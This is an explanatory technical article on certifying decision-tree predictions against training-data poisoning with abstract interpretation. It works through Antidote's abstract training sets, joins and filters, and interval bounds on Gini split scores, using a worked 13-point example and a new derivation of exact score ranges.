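# Abstract Interpretation of Decision-Tree Learning on Poisoned Training Sets

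## What does it mean to prove a tree's prediction safe from poisoned data?

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that labels an input by putting it through a series of yes/no tests. A learning algorithm builds the tree from a training set, which is a set of labeled examples. In a data-poisoning attack, someone adds, removes or relabels training examples to influence the resulting model. Abstract interpretation is a theory developed for checking software, and it allows one calculation to cover many runs of a program. When the program is a decision-tree learner, the calculation can cover its runs on every training set that might have existed before an attacker interfered, and can sometimes prove that the interference did not change a particular prediction.

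Poisoning is a risk wherever outsiders supply training data. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, cite crowdsourcing and online repositories as examples, along with earlier research on planting examples to mislead a malware detector or get past facial recognition. An attacker may want only a single outcome, like the loan applicant in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) who poisons the data so that the model approves their loan. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on proving models safe from poisoning, cites work in which corrupting just 1% of the training data was enough to cause errors of the attacker's choosing.

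A defence against one known attack may still fail against a cleverer one. Drews and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for every attack up to a given size, so they built Antidote, a tool that tries to prove such a guarantee for one prediction at a time. They chose decision trees partly because tree learners usually involve no randomness, which makes them easier to reason about than most learners. Trees are also a demanding test. According to *Decision Trees*, in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. But a different tree can still give the same label to a particular input, and Antidote tries to prove only that this label won't change.

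### How a greedy learner builds a tree

Antidote analyses a simple learner in the style of CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the algorithm that scikit-learn also uses. Finding the best tree for a data set is computationally intractable in general, so practical learners are greedy. They choose the single test, usually called a predicate, that best divides the data, then divide the data and repeat the process on each side without revisiting earlier choices. For numerical data, a predicate typically has the form x ≤ c, where c is a threshold.

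"Best" here means that the two sides come out as unmixed as possible. The standard measure of mixture is Gini impurity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each class in a set, then

Gini impurity = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …

This is the chance that two points drawn at random from the set, with replacement, have different labels. It is zero when all the labels agree and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the set is half and half. To compare predicates, the learner computes a split score for each:

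split score = (size of one side × its Gini impurity) + (size of the other side × its Gini impurity)

The lowest score wins. The weighting by size matters, since otherwise a predicate could look good merely by isolating one point in a perfectly pure set of its own. (scikit-learn divides the whole sum by the number of points, which changes the scores but not their order.)

Drews and colleagues illustrate all this with a data set of 13 points, each with one numerical feature, x, and a colour for its label. The values are 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black, and the other seven are white. Suppose the learner may use just one predicate. Under x ≤ 10, nine points pass, of which seven are white and two black, so the impurity on that side is 7/9 × 2/9 + 2/9 × 7/9, or about 0.35. The four points that fail are all black and have impurity zero. The split score is therefore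 9 × 0.35 + 4 × 0, or about 3.1. Moving the threshold up by one puts another black point among the whites: ten points pass, seven white and three black, with impurity 0.42, and the score rises to 4.2. (Drews and colleagues print about 3.2 for this second score. Their own formula gives 4.2, and x ≤ 10 wins either way.)

| Predicate | Points that pass | Points that fail | Split score |
|---|---|---|---|
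| x ≤ 3 | 3 white, 1 black | 4 white, 5 black | 5.9 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6 white, 2 black | 1 white, 4 black | 4.6 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7 white, 2 black | 4 black | 3.1 |
| x ≤ 11 | 7 white, 3 black | 3 black | 4.2 |

No other threshold does better than x ≤ 10, so that becomes the tree's only test. A deeper tree would repeat the procedure on each side until it reached a preset depth, a side had only one label, or no predicate could divide the side. The sets of points left at the bottom are the leaves. The tree labels a new input by following the tests to a leaf and returning the majority label there. The input 5 passes x ≤ 10 and reaches a leaf with seven white points and two black ones. The tree labels it white because 7/9 of the points there are white. The input 18 fails the test and reaches a leaf with only black points, so the tree labels it black.

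### What it means for a prediction to be robust

Suppose somebody may have added up to two of the 13 points, but we don't know which ones, if any. Would the tree still classify the input 5 as white without them?

The general version of the question has a training set T, which is the data as it stands today, and a poisoning budget n, the largest number of points that the attacker is assumed to have contributed. The candidates for the original, clean training set are all the sets that remain after deleting at most n points from T:

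Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n }

Here T \ T′ means the points of T that are missing from T′. T itself belongs to the collection, since there may have been no attack. Writing L(T)(x) for the label that learner L gives to input x after training on T, Drews and colleagues define the prediction for x as robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δₙ(T).

The definition considers deletions because any points an attacker added are already in T, and deleting exactly those points would restore the clean data. Since nobody can say which points they are, the definition covers every possible deletion up to the attacker's budget, and the right one must be among them. The analyst therefore doesn't have to imagine what a malicious point might look like, even though the attacker could have chosen any feature values and any labels. The definition applies only to data that someone has already collected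 and does not cover points that might arrive later. Attackers who removed honest points or changed labels need a different treatment. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) provides one with the successor tool Antidote-P.

The prediction for the input 5 is robust with a budget of two. Drews and colleagues note that x ≤ 10 remains a best split no matter which two points are removed. The leaf that 5 reaches then has at least five white points and at most two black ones, so white always has the majority.

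But the prediction is not robust at a budget of four. Suppose the attacker had planted the white points at 7, 8, 9 and 10. The clean data would have been a black point at 0, white points at 1, 2 and 3, and black points at 4 and 11 to 14. On those nine points, x ≤ 10 has a split score of 2.4, while x ≤ 3 scores only 1.5 because every point above 3 is black. The learner would have chosen x ≤ 3, and the input 5 would have landed in a leaf of five black points, which changes the prediction.

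The label changes because the deletions move the split, which changes which points vote. Counting votes only in the original leaf would miss this, since removing four white points from that leaf still leaves white ahead three to two. Any proof of robustness therefore has to account for the learner's choice of predicate as well as the final majority, and in a tree of several levels it has to do so at every level the input passes through.

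### Why checking every training set fails

The obvious way to establish robustness is to retrain on every candidate training set and compare the predicted labels. For the 13 points and a budget of two, there are 78 ways to delete two points, 13 to delete one and one to delete none. A computer can easily train all 92 trees.

The number of possible training sets grows very fast with the size of the data and the budget. For 1,000 points and a budget of ten, Drews and colleagues estimate about 10²³. One of their test cases uses 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens from the MNIST collection. At a budget of 50, less than 0.4% of those images, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible training sets. A machine that trained a billion trees every second would need about 10¹³² seconds to cover them all, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

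Testing a random sample of the candidate training sets takes less computation than testing them all, but it can't prove that a prediction is robust. If one sampled set changes the label, the prediction is not robust. Even if a million samples leave the label unchanged, an untested set may still change it, and an attacker has every reason to pick an unusual one.

### Reasoning about many runs at once

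Programmers have long had a similar problem with ordinary software, which may accept more inputs than anyone could test. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a general theory for handling this. The analyst runs the program once on an abstract value that stands for many concrete ones, replacing each operation with a counterpart that works on abstract values. The counterpart must cover every result the original could produce, but it may also cover some impossible ones.

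The simplest abstract value for a number is an interval, which gives a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a program receives a number a between 2 and 5, computes b = a + 3, and returns b − a. The analysis starts with the interval [2, 5] for a and adds 3 to get [5, 8] for b, which is exact. For b − a, it subtracts the largest a from the smallest b to get the lower bound, and the smallest a from the largest b to get the upper bound, which gives [0, 6]. The program always returns 3, but the two intervals don't record that a and b rise and fall together, so the analysis must include combinations that never occur.

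That loose answer still proves that the program never returns a negative number for any possible a, including all the fractions between 2 and 5. It cannot prove that the result stays below 4, although this is true. An analysis is sound if everything it proves is correct, and complete if it can prove every correct statement of the kind in question. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation*, an online guide to the theory, that for any interesting property of programs, no automatic tool can always finish, always be right and always find a proof where one exists.

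Drews and colleagues also describe their method as sound but "necessarily incomplete", though the necessity here is arguably more practical. A finite training set has finitely many subsets, so checking them all would eventually settle every case. Antidote is incomplete so that it can give an answer within a reasonable time. It is still sound, which is essential for security because an unsound tool might declare a prediction safe when an attack on it exists, whereas a sound but incomplete tool can only fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe.

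In the 13-point example, the abstract value consists of the training set and the number two, because up to two points may have been deleted. The share of white points in the leaf x ≤ 10 then becomes an interval. The share is highest, at 1, if the two missing points are the black ones at 0 and 4, and lowest, at 5/7 (about 0.71), if both are white. This interval lies entirely above one half, so white wins in every case, and one calculation replaces 92 comparisons of the final vote. The proof must also rule out a harmful change of predicate, so the split scores need intervals too.

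### What a certificate covers

When the calculation succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is a proof that the predicted label for one input is the same for every training set within the budget. When it fails, Antidote returns "Don't know". An attack may exist, or the prediction may be robust and the intervals too loose to prove it.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. The 13 points include a black one at 4. A new input of 4 satisfies x ≤ 10, so the tree labels it white, and for the same reasons as before, deleting any two points doesn't change this. The prediction is robust even though it contradicts the only example at that value. A prediction can be robust but wrong because the data were misleading to begin with or because a tree of that depth cannot express the true pattern. Certificates are therefore most useful for trees that are already accurate.

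A certificate for one input does not extend to its neighbours. The tree learned from the full data labels the input 11 black. If the training point at 11 is deleted, the predicates x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 divide the remaining points identically, so their scores tie and the learner may choose either. If it chooses x ≤ 11, the input 11 falls on the white side. One deletion can therefore change this prediction, even though the same tree's prediction for 5 survives any two. Drews and colleagues call the property local for this reason. To assess how robust a whole model is to poisoning, one has to run the analysis on many inputs and report the share it can certify.

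The proof assumes a budget, which is the maximum number of points an attacker could have contributed. This number can't be derived mathematically and has to be justified by knowledge of how the data was collected, such as a limit on how many records each contributor could submit. In the example above, the certificate for the input 5 at n = 2 is correct but doesn't cover an attacker who planted four points. Similarly, a certificate at a budget of 64 provides little assurance if a single anonymous account supplied 500 records. The proof also applies only to a particular learning algorithm with a particular maximum depth, so it doesn't cover training with a different impurity measure or pruning the tree afterwards.

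In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that contain a distinctive pattern, the trigger, and later puts the same trigger into an input to get a chosen label. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) models this with an attacker who may corrupt both the training set and the test input, with separate limits on how many training examples change, how far their features and labels move, and how far the test input moves. For a prediction to be robust under this definition, the label must stay the same under every allowed combination of these changes. Antidote's definition allows changes only to the training set.

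A malware author might plant harmless files containing a peculiar string of bytes in a detector's training data, then submit a malicious file containing the same string. If Antidote certifies the label "harmless" for the submitted file, and the planted files are within the budget, then a tree trained on clean data would also have labeled it harmless, so the planted files did not cause the mistake. But the certificate does not show that the same file without the string would also be labeled harmless. Even a tree trained on clean data might test a feature that the string alters, and to rule that out, the proof would have to cover changes to the input too.

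## How can one object represent every possible training set?

Antidote certifies one prediction at a time, so it needs only the part of the tree that the input passes through. Any decision tree is equivalent to a list of traces, one for each leaf. A trace is the sequence of predicates on the path from the root to the leaf, together with the leaf's label. The one-predicate tree for the 13 points has two traces: x ≤ 10 leads to white, and x > 10 leads to black. Every input satisfies the predicates of exactly one trace, so the rest of the tree doesn't affect the input's label.

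Drews and colleagues therefore analyse a learner that builds a single trace. Drews (2020), in *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, a doctoral dissertation with a longer account of Antidote, sets the learner out in pseudocode. Given a training set T, an input x and a maximum depth d, it works like this:

1. If all the points in T have the same label, stop.
2. Choose the predicate with the lowest split score. If no predicate divides T, stop.
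3. Keep the points of T that fall on the same side of the predicate as x, and discard the rest.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the loop has already run d times.

The learner then returns the majority label among the remaining points. For the input 18, it chooses x ≤ 10, keeps the four points above 10 and returns black. With a larger d it would still stop there, because all four points are black.

This shortcut gives x the same label as building the whole tree would. An ordinary learner also chooses each predicate using only the training points that reach that part of the tree, so its choices on other branches can't affect the path x takes. Running the loop for every training point would recover the full tree.

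The analysis of the trace-based learner never has to represent a tree. An ordinary learner could output a huge number of trees with different shapes across all the possible training sets, so an analysis of it would need an abstract value that represents a set of trees. Drews and colleagues call this a nontrivial problem in program analysis. The trace-based learner keeps track of only the current training set, the latest predicate and the list of predicates so far. The analysis can ignore the list because the label depends only on which points are left at the end. It therefore has to represent only a collection of training sets and a collection of predicates. Antidote stores the set of predicates directly, but the training sets need a more compact representation.

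### A set and a number

Antidote represents a collection of training sets by a pair ⟨T, n⟩, known as an abstract training set. It stands for every subset of T that lacks at most n of T's points. Abstract interpretation has a standard symbol, γ, for the function that takes an abstract object to the collection of concrete objects it stands for. In that notation,

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = Δₙ(T)

where Δₙ(T) is the collection from the definition of robustness. If T is the data as it stands today and n is the poisoning budget, ⟨T, n⟩ covers every candidate for the clean training set and nothing else. The analysis therefore starts with no imprecision at all, and any that it has at the end must come from the operations along the way.

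The pair also takes little space to store, since it consists of one data set and one integer no matter how many training sets it represents. Antidote doesn't have to list these sets because a tree learner works with counts, such as the number of white points that satisfy x ≤ 10. This count is seven in the 13-point example, so with a budget of two it must be between five and seven in every training set the pair represents.

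Sometimes one pair covers everything that another does. Drews and colleagues define an ordering for this, written ⊑:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ if and only if T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ ≤ n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|

The subtraction is needed because a training set from the first pair lacks up to n₁ points of T₁ and also every point of T₂ that isn't in T₁. The second pair allows at most n₂ missing points in total, so n₁ can be at most n₂ minus the number of points in T₂ that aren't in T₁. For example, let T be the 13 points and let S be T without the point at 14. Then ⟨S, 1⟩ ⊑ ⟨T, 2⟩, since a set from the first pair lacks the point at 14 and at most one other. But ⟨S, 2⟩ is not below ⟨T, 2⟩, because it includes sets that lack three of the 13 points.

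Replacing a pair with a larger one in this ordering is always sound, because the larger pair covers every training set the original did. But it may also cover sets that no attacker could have left behind, and a proof must hold for those as well.

### Keeping one side of a split

In step 3 the learner discards the points on the wrong side of the predicate. Write Tφ for the points of T that satisfy a predicate φ. The abstract version of keeping that side is

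⟨T, n⟩ restricted to φ = ⟨Tφ, min(n, |Tφ|)⟩

and the version for the points that fail φ has the same form. With a budget of two, restricting the 13 points to x ≤ 10 gives a pair with nine points and a budget of two. Restricting them to x > 10 gives a pair with four points, and again a budget of two.

Each side gets the whole budget because nobody knows where the attacker's two points are. Both could be among the nine points that satisfy x ≤ 10, or among the four that don't. An analysis that divided the budget in proportion to size would miss an attacker who put both points on one side. The minimum in the formula matters only when a side has fewer points than the budget, since a set can't lose more points than it has.

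This rule is exact for a single side. If a subset of Tφ lacks at most n points, adding back all the points of T that fail φ gives a training set within the original budget, so the subset could have reached this side of the split. The rule becomes pessimistic only when a calculation uses both sides together, as the split score does. With a budget of two, for example, such a calculation would allow two deletions on each side, or four in all.

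As the analysis goes down the trace, the budget stays at two points while the data shrink, so it rises from 15% of the 13 points to 22% of the nine and half of the four. A real attacker who can concentrate on one region of the data has the same advantage, which is one reason deep trees are hard to certify.

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* proves that the rule is also sound for Antidote-P, where the budget can be the number of points an attacker may relabel. A predicate tests only an input's features, so a relabelled point stays on the same side of the split, and all the relabelled points might again be on the side that x falls on.

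### Joining two abstract training sets

The learner may choose one predicate on some training sets and a different one on others. The analysis then has two pairs, one for each possibility. In its simplest version, which uses the box domain, it replaces them with a single pair that covers both. This operation is the join, written ⊔:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, n′⟩, where n′ = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)

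The joined pair covers every training set that either original pair covers. Let T′ be a training set from the first pair. It is a subset of T₁, so it is also a subset of T₁ ∪ T₂. T′ lacks at most n₁ points of T₁, and it lacks all |T₂ \ T₁| points that are in T₂ but not in T₁. In total, it lacks at most |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ points of T₁ ∪ T₂, which is no more than n′, so the joined pair covers T′. The same argument with the subscripts exchanged applies to training sets from the second pair.

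Drews and colleagues give a small example. One pair has the points a and b with a budget of two, and the other has a, b and c, also with a budget of two. The union is {a, b, c}. The first term in the maximum is 0 + 2 and the second is 1 + 2, so the new budget is three:

⟨{a, b}, 2⟩ ⊔ ⟨{a, b, c}, 2⟩ = ⟨{a, b, c}, 3⟩

The budget has to rise because the first pair allows both a and b to be missing, which leaves the empty set, and the empty set lacks all three points in the union. The join adds no spurious sets here, because the second pair already covers every subset of {a, b, c} except the empty set, which the first pair covers.

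Other joins add training sets that neither pair contained. For example, ⟨{a}, 0⟩ covers only {a} and ⟨{b}, 0⟩ covers only {b}, but their join, ⟨{a, b}, 1⟩, also covers {a, b}. No formula that returns a single pair can avoid this, because the join is always the smallest pair that covers both originals. Its set has to contain T₁ and T₂, and its budget has to allow for a training set that lacks n₁ points of T₁ and everything found only in T₂, or one that lacks n₂ points of T₂ and everything found only in T₁.

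### Filtering when several predicates are possible

The analysis can now carry out step 3 without knowing which predicate the learner chose. Its selection step returns a set Ψ containing every predicate it can't rule out as the best split. For each predicate in Ψ, the abstract filter restricts ⟨T, n⟩ to the side that x falls on, and it then joins the results.

With a budget of one, the predicate x ≤ 10 is a best split whichever point is missing, but x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 11 can each tie with it after one particular deletion. If the selection step returns only these three predicates, the input 5 satisfies all of them.

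| Candidate | When the learner could choose it | Points of T on the input's side |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 9 | The point at 10 is missing | 6 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 10 | Always | 7 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 11 | The point at 11 is missing | 7 white, 3 black |

Each restriction has a budget of one. Joining the first two gives the nine points up to 10 with a budget of two, and joining the third to that result gives ten points with a budget of three. Even if all three missing points are white, white still leads four to three. A tree of depth one therefore labels the input 5 white for every training set within the original budget.

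The margin is much narrower than it should be. With one deletion, the worst leaf the learner could actually produce for this input has six white points and two black ones. The join accounts for some of the difference. The rest arises because the filter applies each candidate predicate to all the training sets, including those on which the learner would never choose it. For example, the learner can choose x ≤ 11 only if the black point at 11 is missing, yet the restriction to x ≤ 11 still covers training sets that contain this point. The analysis stores the possible predicates separately from the possible training sets and does not record which predicates go with which sets. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness when two numbers rise and fall together, because it does not track the relationship between them.

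Here all the candidates put the input on the same side. When they don't, the filter has to join sets that may share few points, and the budget can rise much faster.

If no candidate puts x on a particular side, that side should contribute nothing to the join. (Drews and colleagues write this empty contribution as ⟨∅, 0⟩, but it has to be a special symbol. As an ordinary pair, ⟨∅, 0⟩ stands for a collection with one member, the empty training set. Putting it through the join formula would raise the other pair's budget to the full size of its set.)

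### Handling the learner's two stopping tests

The loop contains two tests that can end it early, and their outcomes may differ between training sets. Abstract interpretation usually follows every branch that some training set could take, then joins the results. For each branch, the analysis also narrows the abstract object, where possible, to the training sets that would take that branch.

The first test is whether all the labels agree. For each class i, let Tᵢ be the points of T with that label. A training set can be pure in class i only if every other point is missing, which takes |T \ Tᵢ| deletions. If this is more than n, no training set within the budget is pure in that class. Otherwise the sets that are pure in class i are the ones that the following pair covers:

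⟨Tᵢ, n − |T \ Tᵢ|⟩

When deletions make a set pure, the analysis subtracts them from the budget. The full set of 13 points has seven white and six black, so deleting the two points the budget allows can't make it pure, and the analysis ignores the branch for pure sets. In a deeper tree, the analysis tests for purity again after x ≤ 10 has reduced the data to seven white points and two black ones. Deleting both black points would leave only white ones, so the branch is possible. Its pair has the seven white points and a budget of zero.

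If more than one class passes this check, the analysis joins their pairs. It then cannot produce a certificate, because the joined pair covers some training sets with only white points and others with only black points, so no label is the most common in all of them.

On the other branch, where the labels are mixed, the analysis passes on ⟨T, n⟩ unchanged. The pair still includes the pure training sets, on which a real learner would have stopped. In the nine-point example, this is the most precise pair possible. The full set is mixed, so the pair must contain all nine points. The set that remains after deleting two white points is also mixed, so the budget must be at least two. The analysis stays sound because continuing with the pure set only adds an extra case.

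The second test is whether the learner found a predicate that divides the data. To represent a failure, the selection step can add a special null predicate, written ◇, to Ψ. If Ψ contains ◇, the analysis sends a copy of the current pair to the end of the program as one of the possible final states, then deletes ◇ from Ψ and continues the loop with the remaining predicates. If Ψ does not contain ◇, every training set in the collection has some predicate that divides it, and the analysis only continues the loop.

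When the loop ends, the analysis joins the pairs from every exit, whether the loop stopped because the labels agreed, the predicates ran out or it reached depth d. Drews proves that the resulting pair is sound, meaning that it covers the set of points the ordinary learner would end with if it started from any training set within the budget. The proof relies on each abstract operation being sound. If one label has the majority in every set that the final pair covers, the prediction is robust.

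## How are impurity and split scores bounded?

An ordinary learner computes one split score for each predicate and picks the predicate with the lowest score. On an abstract training set ⟨T, n⟩, a predicate's score can differ across the training sets that the pair covers, so Antidote computes an interval that contains all of these scores. It follows the same steps as the ordinary calculation, but with intervals in place of numbers. It computes class shares from counts, Gini impurity from class shares, and the split score from impurity and size.

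### The share of each class

Suppose a set has N points, c of them in a given class, and up to n of the N points may be missing. Drews and colleagues enclose the share of that class in the interval

[ max(0, c − n) / N , min(c, N − n) / (N − n) ]

For the leaf with seven white points and two black ones, a budget of two gives [5/9, 1] for white's share and [0, 2/7] for black's. The lower bound for white is loose, since deleting two white points leaves five out of seven, or 5/7. The formula gives 5/9 because interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent, so this bound subtracts the deleted points from the numerator but leaves them in the denominator.

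The remedy is to work out the extreme cases before dividing. Let k be the smaller of n and c, which is the most points of the class that can be missing, and let m be the smaller of n and N − c, which is the most points of other classes that can be missing. The exact interval is

[ (c − k) / (N − k) , c / (N − m) ]

White's interval is now [5/7, 1]. Only the lower end has changed, since the upper ends of the two formulas always agree. (If the budget is large enough to delete the whole set, both versions use [0, 1].)

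Antidote-P uses the exact form, and *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* proves that no narrower interval would be sound. A class's share falls when its own points go missing and rises when other points do, so each extreme comes from spending the whole budget on one kind of deletion. (The formula printed there caps the deletions from each of the other classes separately, instead of capping their total. With two classes this makes no difference. With three classes of five points each and a budget of two, it gives an upper end of 5/11, when the true maximum is 5/13.)

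The choice of formula can decide whether a certificate exists. For the input 5 and a budget of one, the filter produced a pair with seven white points, three black points and a budget of three. The simple formula gives at least 4/10 for white and at most 3/7 for black. Since 3/7 is slightly larger than 4/10, the analysis would return "Don't know". The exact formula gives at least 4/7 for white and at most 3/7 for black, which proves that white wins. In general, the exact intervals put one class ahead of another precisely when it leads by more than n points, so they lose no precision in the final vote.

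### From shares to a split score

The remaining steps use ordinary interval arithmetic. If a share p lies in [l, u], then 1 − p lies in [1 − u, 1 − l]. The product of two intervals of non-negative numbers runs from the product of their lower ends to the product of their upper ends. The impurity is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes. The size of a set with N points lies in [N − n, N]. To score a split, the analysis multiplies each side's size interval by its impurity interval and adds the two results.

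Take the predicate x ≤ 10 on the 13 points, with a budget of one. The numbers that follow are new calculations from the published formulas, using the exact shares. The nine points that satisfy the predicate include seven white ones, so white's share lies in [6/8, 7/8] and black's in [1/8, 2/8]. For each class, p(1 − p) lies in

[0.75, 0.875] × [0.125, 0.25] ≈ [0.094, 0.219]

The impurity is therefore in [0.1875, 0.4375]. Multiplying by the size interval, [8, 9], gives [1.5, 3.94]. All four points on the other side are black, so its impurity is zero whichever point is missing. The interval for the whole score is therefore also [1.5, 3.94].

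With the simple shares, the split's score interval would be [1.33, 5.63]. This interval is wider partly because the simple formula gives black a share of [0.75, 1] on the side with only black points, which allows for some impurity in a set that can't have any.

The predicate x ≤ 4 is a much worse split. It leaves three white and two black points on one side and four of each color on the other. With the exact shares, the first side contributes [1, 3.75] and the second [2.57, 5.22], for a total of [3.57, 8.97].

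A budget of one allows only 14 training sets, so we can check these intervals by trying every deletion. The true scores for x ≤ 10 run from 1.75 to 3.11, and those for x ≤ 4 from 5.5 to 6.4. Both intervals are sound but far too wide. The upper end of 8.97 is impossible, because Gini impurity can't exceed 0.5 with two classes, so no score for 13 points can exceed 6.5. The width also makes the two intervals overlap, so the analysis can't rule out x ≤ 4 as the best split, although x ≤ 10 scores better on all 14 training sets.

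### Where the extra width comes from

Interval arithmetic treats all quantities as independent, even repeats of the same quantity, which is why it gave [0, 6] for b − a in the earlier example. This is called the dependency problem, and it arises in several places in the split score. The table starts from the true range and adds one simplification per row until it reaches the interval that the formulas produce.

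| Calculation at a budget of one | x ≤ 10 | x ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Try every deletion | [1.75, 3.11] | [5.5, 6.4] |
| Allow one deletion on each side | [1.75, 3.11] | [4.93, 6.4] |
| Also let size and impurity vary independently | [1.75, 3.38] | [4.93, 6.5] |
| Also let p and 1 − p vary independently | [1.5, 3.94] | [3.57, 8.97] |

The second row has an extra deletion because each side of the split receives the whole budget. The extra deletion makes no difference to x ≤ 10, because deleting a point from the all-black side doesn't change the score.

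Size and impurity also depend on each other. Among the nine points up to 10, impurity is highest, at 0.375, when a white point is missing. Only eight points then remain, so size times impurity is 8 × 0.375 = 3. The interval calculation instead multiplies 0.375 by nine, which gives a higher bound of 3.375.

Most of the excess comes from treating p and 1 − p as independent. On the smaller side of x ≤ 4, white's share p is between 0.5 and 0.75, so p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, at p = 0.5. Interval arithmetic instead multiplies the largest p, 0.75, by the largest 1 − p, 0.5, and gets 0.375. Adding the same amount for black gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the impurity. This part of the excess is easy to avoid because p(1 − p) rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, so its range over any interval follows from its values at the two endpoints and, if the interval contains it, at 0.5. With two classes, computing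 the product this way would give the third row of the table instead of the fourth.

For two classes, the published formulas simplify enough to show how the excess grows. Suppose one side has w white and b black points, N in total, and the budget is no larger than w or b. Its true contribution with nothing missing is 2wb/N. The interval's upper end is that number multiplied by (N / (N − n))², and its lower end is

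2(w − n)(b − n) / (N − n)

The lower end removes n points from both colours but reduces the size by only n, as if the attacker had used the budget twice on the same side. The factor in the upper end depends on the fraction of the side that could be missing. If the budget is 1% of the side, the upper end is about 2% too high. At 10% it is about 23% too high, and at 50% it is four times the true value. The budget is usually a larger fraction of the set further down the trace, so the scores tend to be less precise.

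The excess also depends on how mixed the labels are. Consider a side with 1,000 points and a budget of ten:

| Labels on the side | True range | Interval from the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 500 white, 500 black | [494.9, 500] | [485.1, 510.2] |
| 900 white, 100 black | [163.6, 180] | [161.8, 183.7] |

The interval for the evenly mixed side is about five times too wide, while the one for the purer side is only a third too wide. So the formulas are least precise for bad splits. This makes bad splits harder to discard, because the analysis can discard one only by proving that its score stays high.

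### The exact range of a split score

It is possible to avoid all of this excess by simplifying the score before bounding it. The following derivation does not appear in either of the Antidote papers. The shares on one side of a split add up to one, so its impurity is 1 − Σpᵢ², where Σ means a sum over the classes. Multiplying by the size N and writing each share as cᵢ/N gives

size × impurity = N − (Σcᵢ²) / N

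With two classes, this is 2wb/(w + b), the harmonic mean of the two counts. Size and impurity no longer appear separately, so only the counts can vary.

Treat the counts as continuous for a moment, and consider what happens when the count of one class, k, changes. The derivative of the expression is

1 − 2pₖ + Σpᵢ² = (1 − pₖ)² + (the sum of pᵢ² over the other classes)

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. Adding a point therefore can't lower the score, and deleting one can't raise it, so the exact upper bound is the score on the full data, which the learner computes anyway. Deleting a white point from the nine raises their impurity from 0.346 to 0.375, but the score still falls from 3.11 to 3 because the loss of size outweighs the rise in impurity.

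The derivative is never more than 2, so n deletions lower a split score by at most 2n, however many points or classes there are.

Finding the exact lower bound means finding the way to use the deletion budget that lowers the score most. Each class on each side of the split forms a group of points, so two classes give four groups. The expression N − (Σcᵢ²)/N is concave because cᵢ²/N is jointly convex in cᵢ and N, and the sum over the two sides is also concave. If an attack deletes some but not all of the points in each of two groups, deletions can be shifted from one group to the other while the total stays fixed. By concavity, the score can't rise in both directions, so the attacker can shift deletions one way without making the attack worse, until one of the two groups is untouched or has no points left. The minimum is therefore reached by an attack that partly deletes at most one group.

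With two classes, finding the lowest score requires checking only two deletion patterns. For a fixed number of deletions on one side, the product wb is smallest when they all come from the less common colour. The attacker should therefore delete the minority points on one side, then use any remaining budget on the minority points on the other, so the two patterns differ only in which side comes first. For x ≤ 4 with a budget of two, deleting the two black points on the smaller side leaves that side pure and gives a score of 4. Starting on the other side gives 5.07, and deleting one point from each side gives 4.93. Trying all 92 training sets confirms that the exact range is [4, 6.4], while the published formulas give [1.33, 13.78].

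Computing the exact range thus takes three evaluations of the ordinary score for each predicate, one for the upper end and two for the lower. With more classes, the attacker should still delete the smallest classes on a side first, but there may be more ways to divide the budget between the sides. The argument also works for entropy, another common measure of impurity, because size times entropy is concave too, and deleting a point never increases it.

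No published tool for certifying trees against poisoning appears to use this range. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* leaves tighter bounds to future work and suggests replacing intervals with a more complex abstract domain. At least for deletions, the split score doesn't need a more complex domain, because this range is still an interval that the rest of the analysis could use unchanged.

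### Similar bounds in other tree algorithms

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces GROOT, an algorithm for training trees that withstand an attacker's changes to their inputs. The attacker can push points across a threshold but can't delete them. GROOT uses a formula to find the number of moved points that gives the split its worst Gini score, then checks the whole numbers on either side of the solution. Like the derivation above, this optimises the score directly and takes constant time for each candidate split.

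Other work uses a single worst-case constant to bound the effect of changing the training data. Bressan, Damay and Sozio (2022), in *Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees*, study how to keep a tree up to date as examples are inserted and deleted. They use Gini gain, the impurity before a split minus the split score divided by the number of points. On any one training set, the predicate with the highest gain also has the lowest score. For data with two classes, they prove that changing a fraction f of the points changes the gain of any split by at most 12f. For ten deletions from 1,000 points, the bound allows a change of 0.12, equivalent to about 120 in the split score. The same deletions can lower the score itself by at most 20. The comparison is a little unfair because their bound also covers insertions and the change in impurity before the split. For one deletion from the 13 points, however, the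 bound allows a change of 0.92. The gain can never exceed 0.5, so the bound gives no useful information in that case.

*MIST* (2026), a later paper on trees that learn from a stream of data, proves a bound with a smaller constant. For any data set of N samples, replacing one sample changes the gain by at most 4/N. The paper also proves that this bound is tight for the most sensitive data sets. The exact range uses the actual counts, so it can be much narrower when a particular split is stable.

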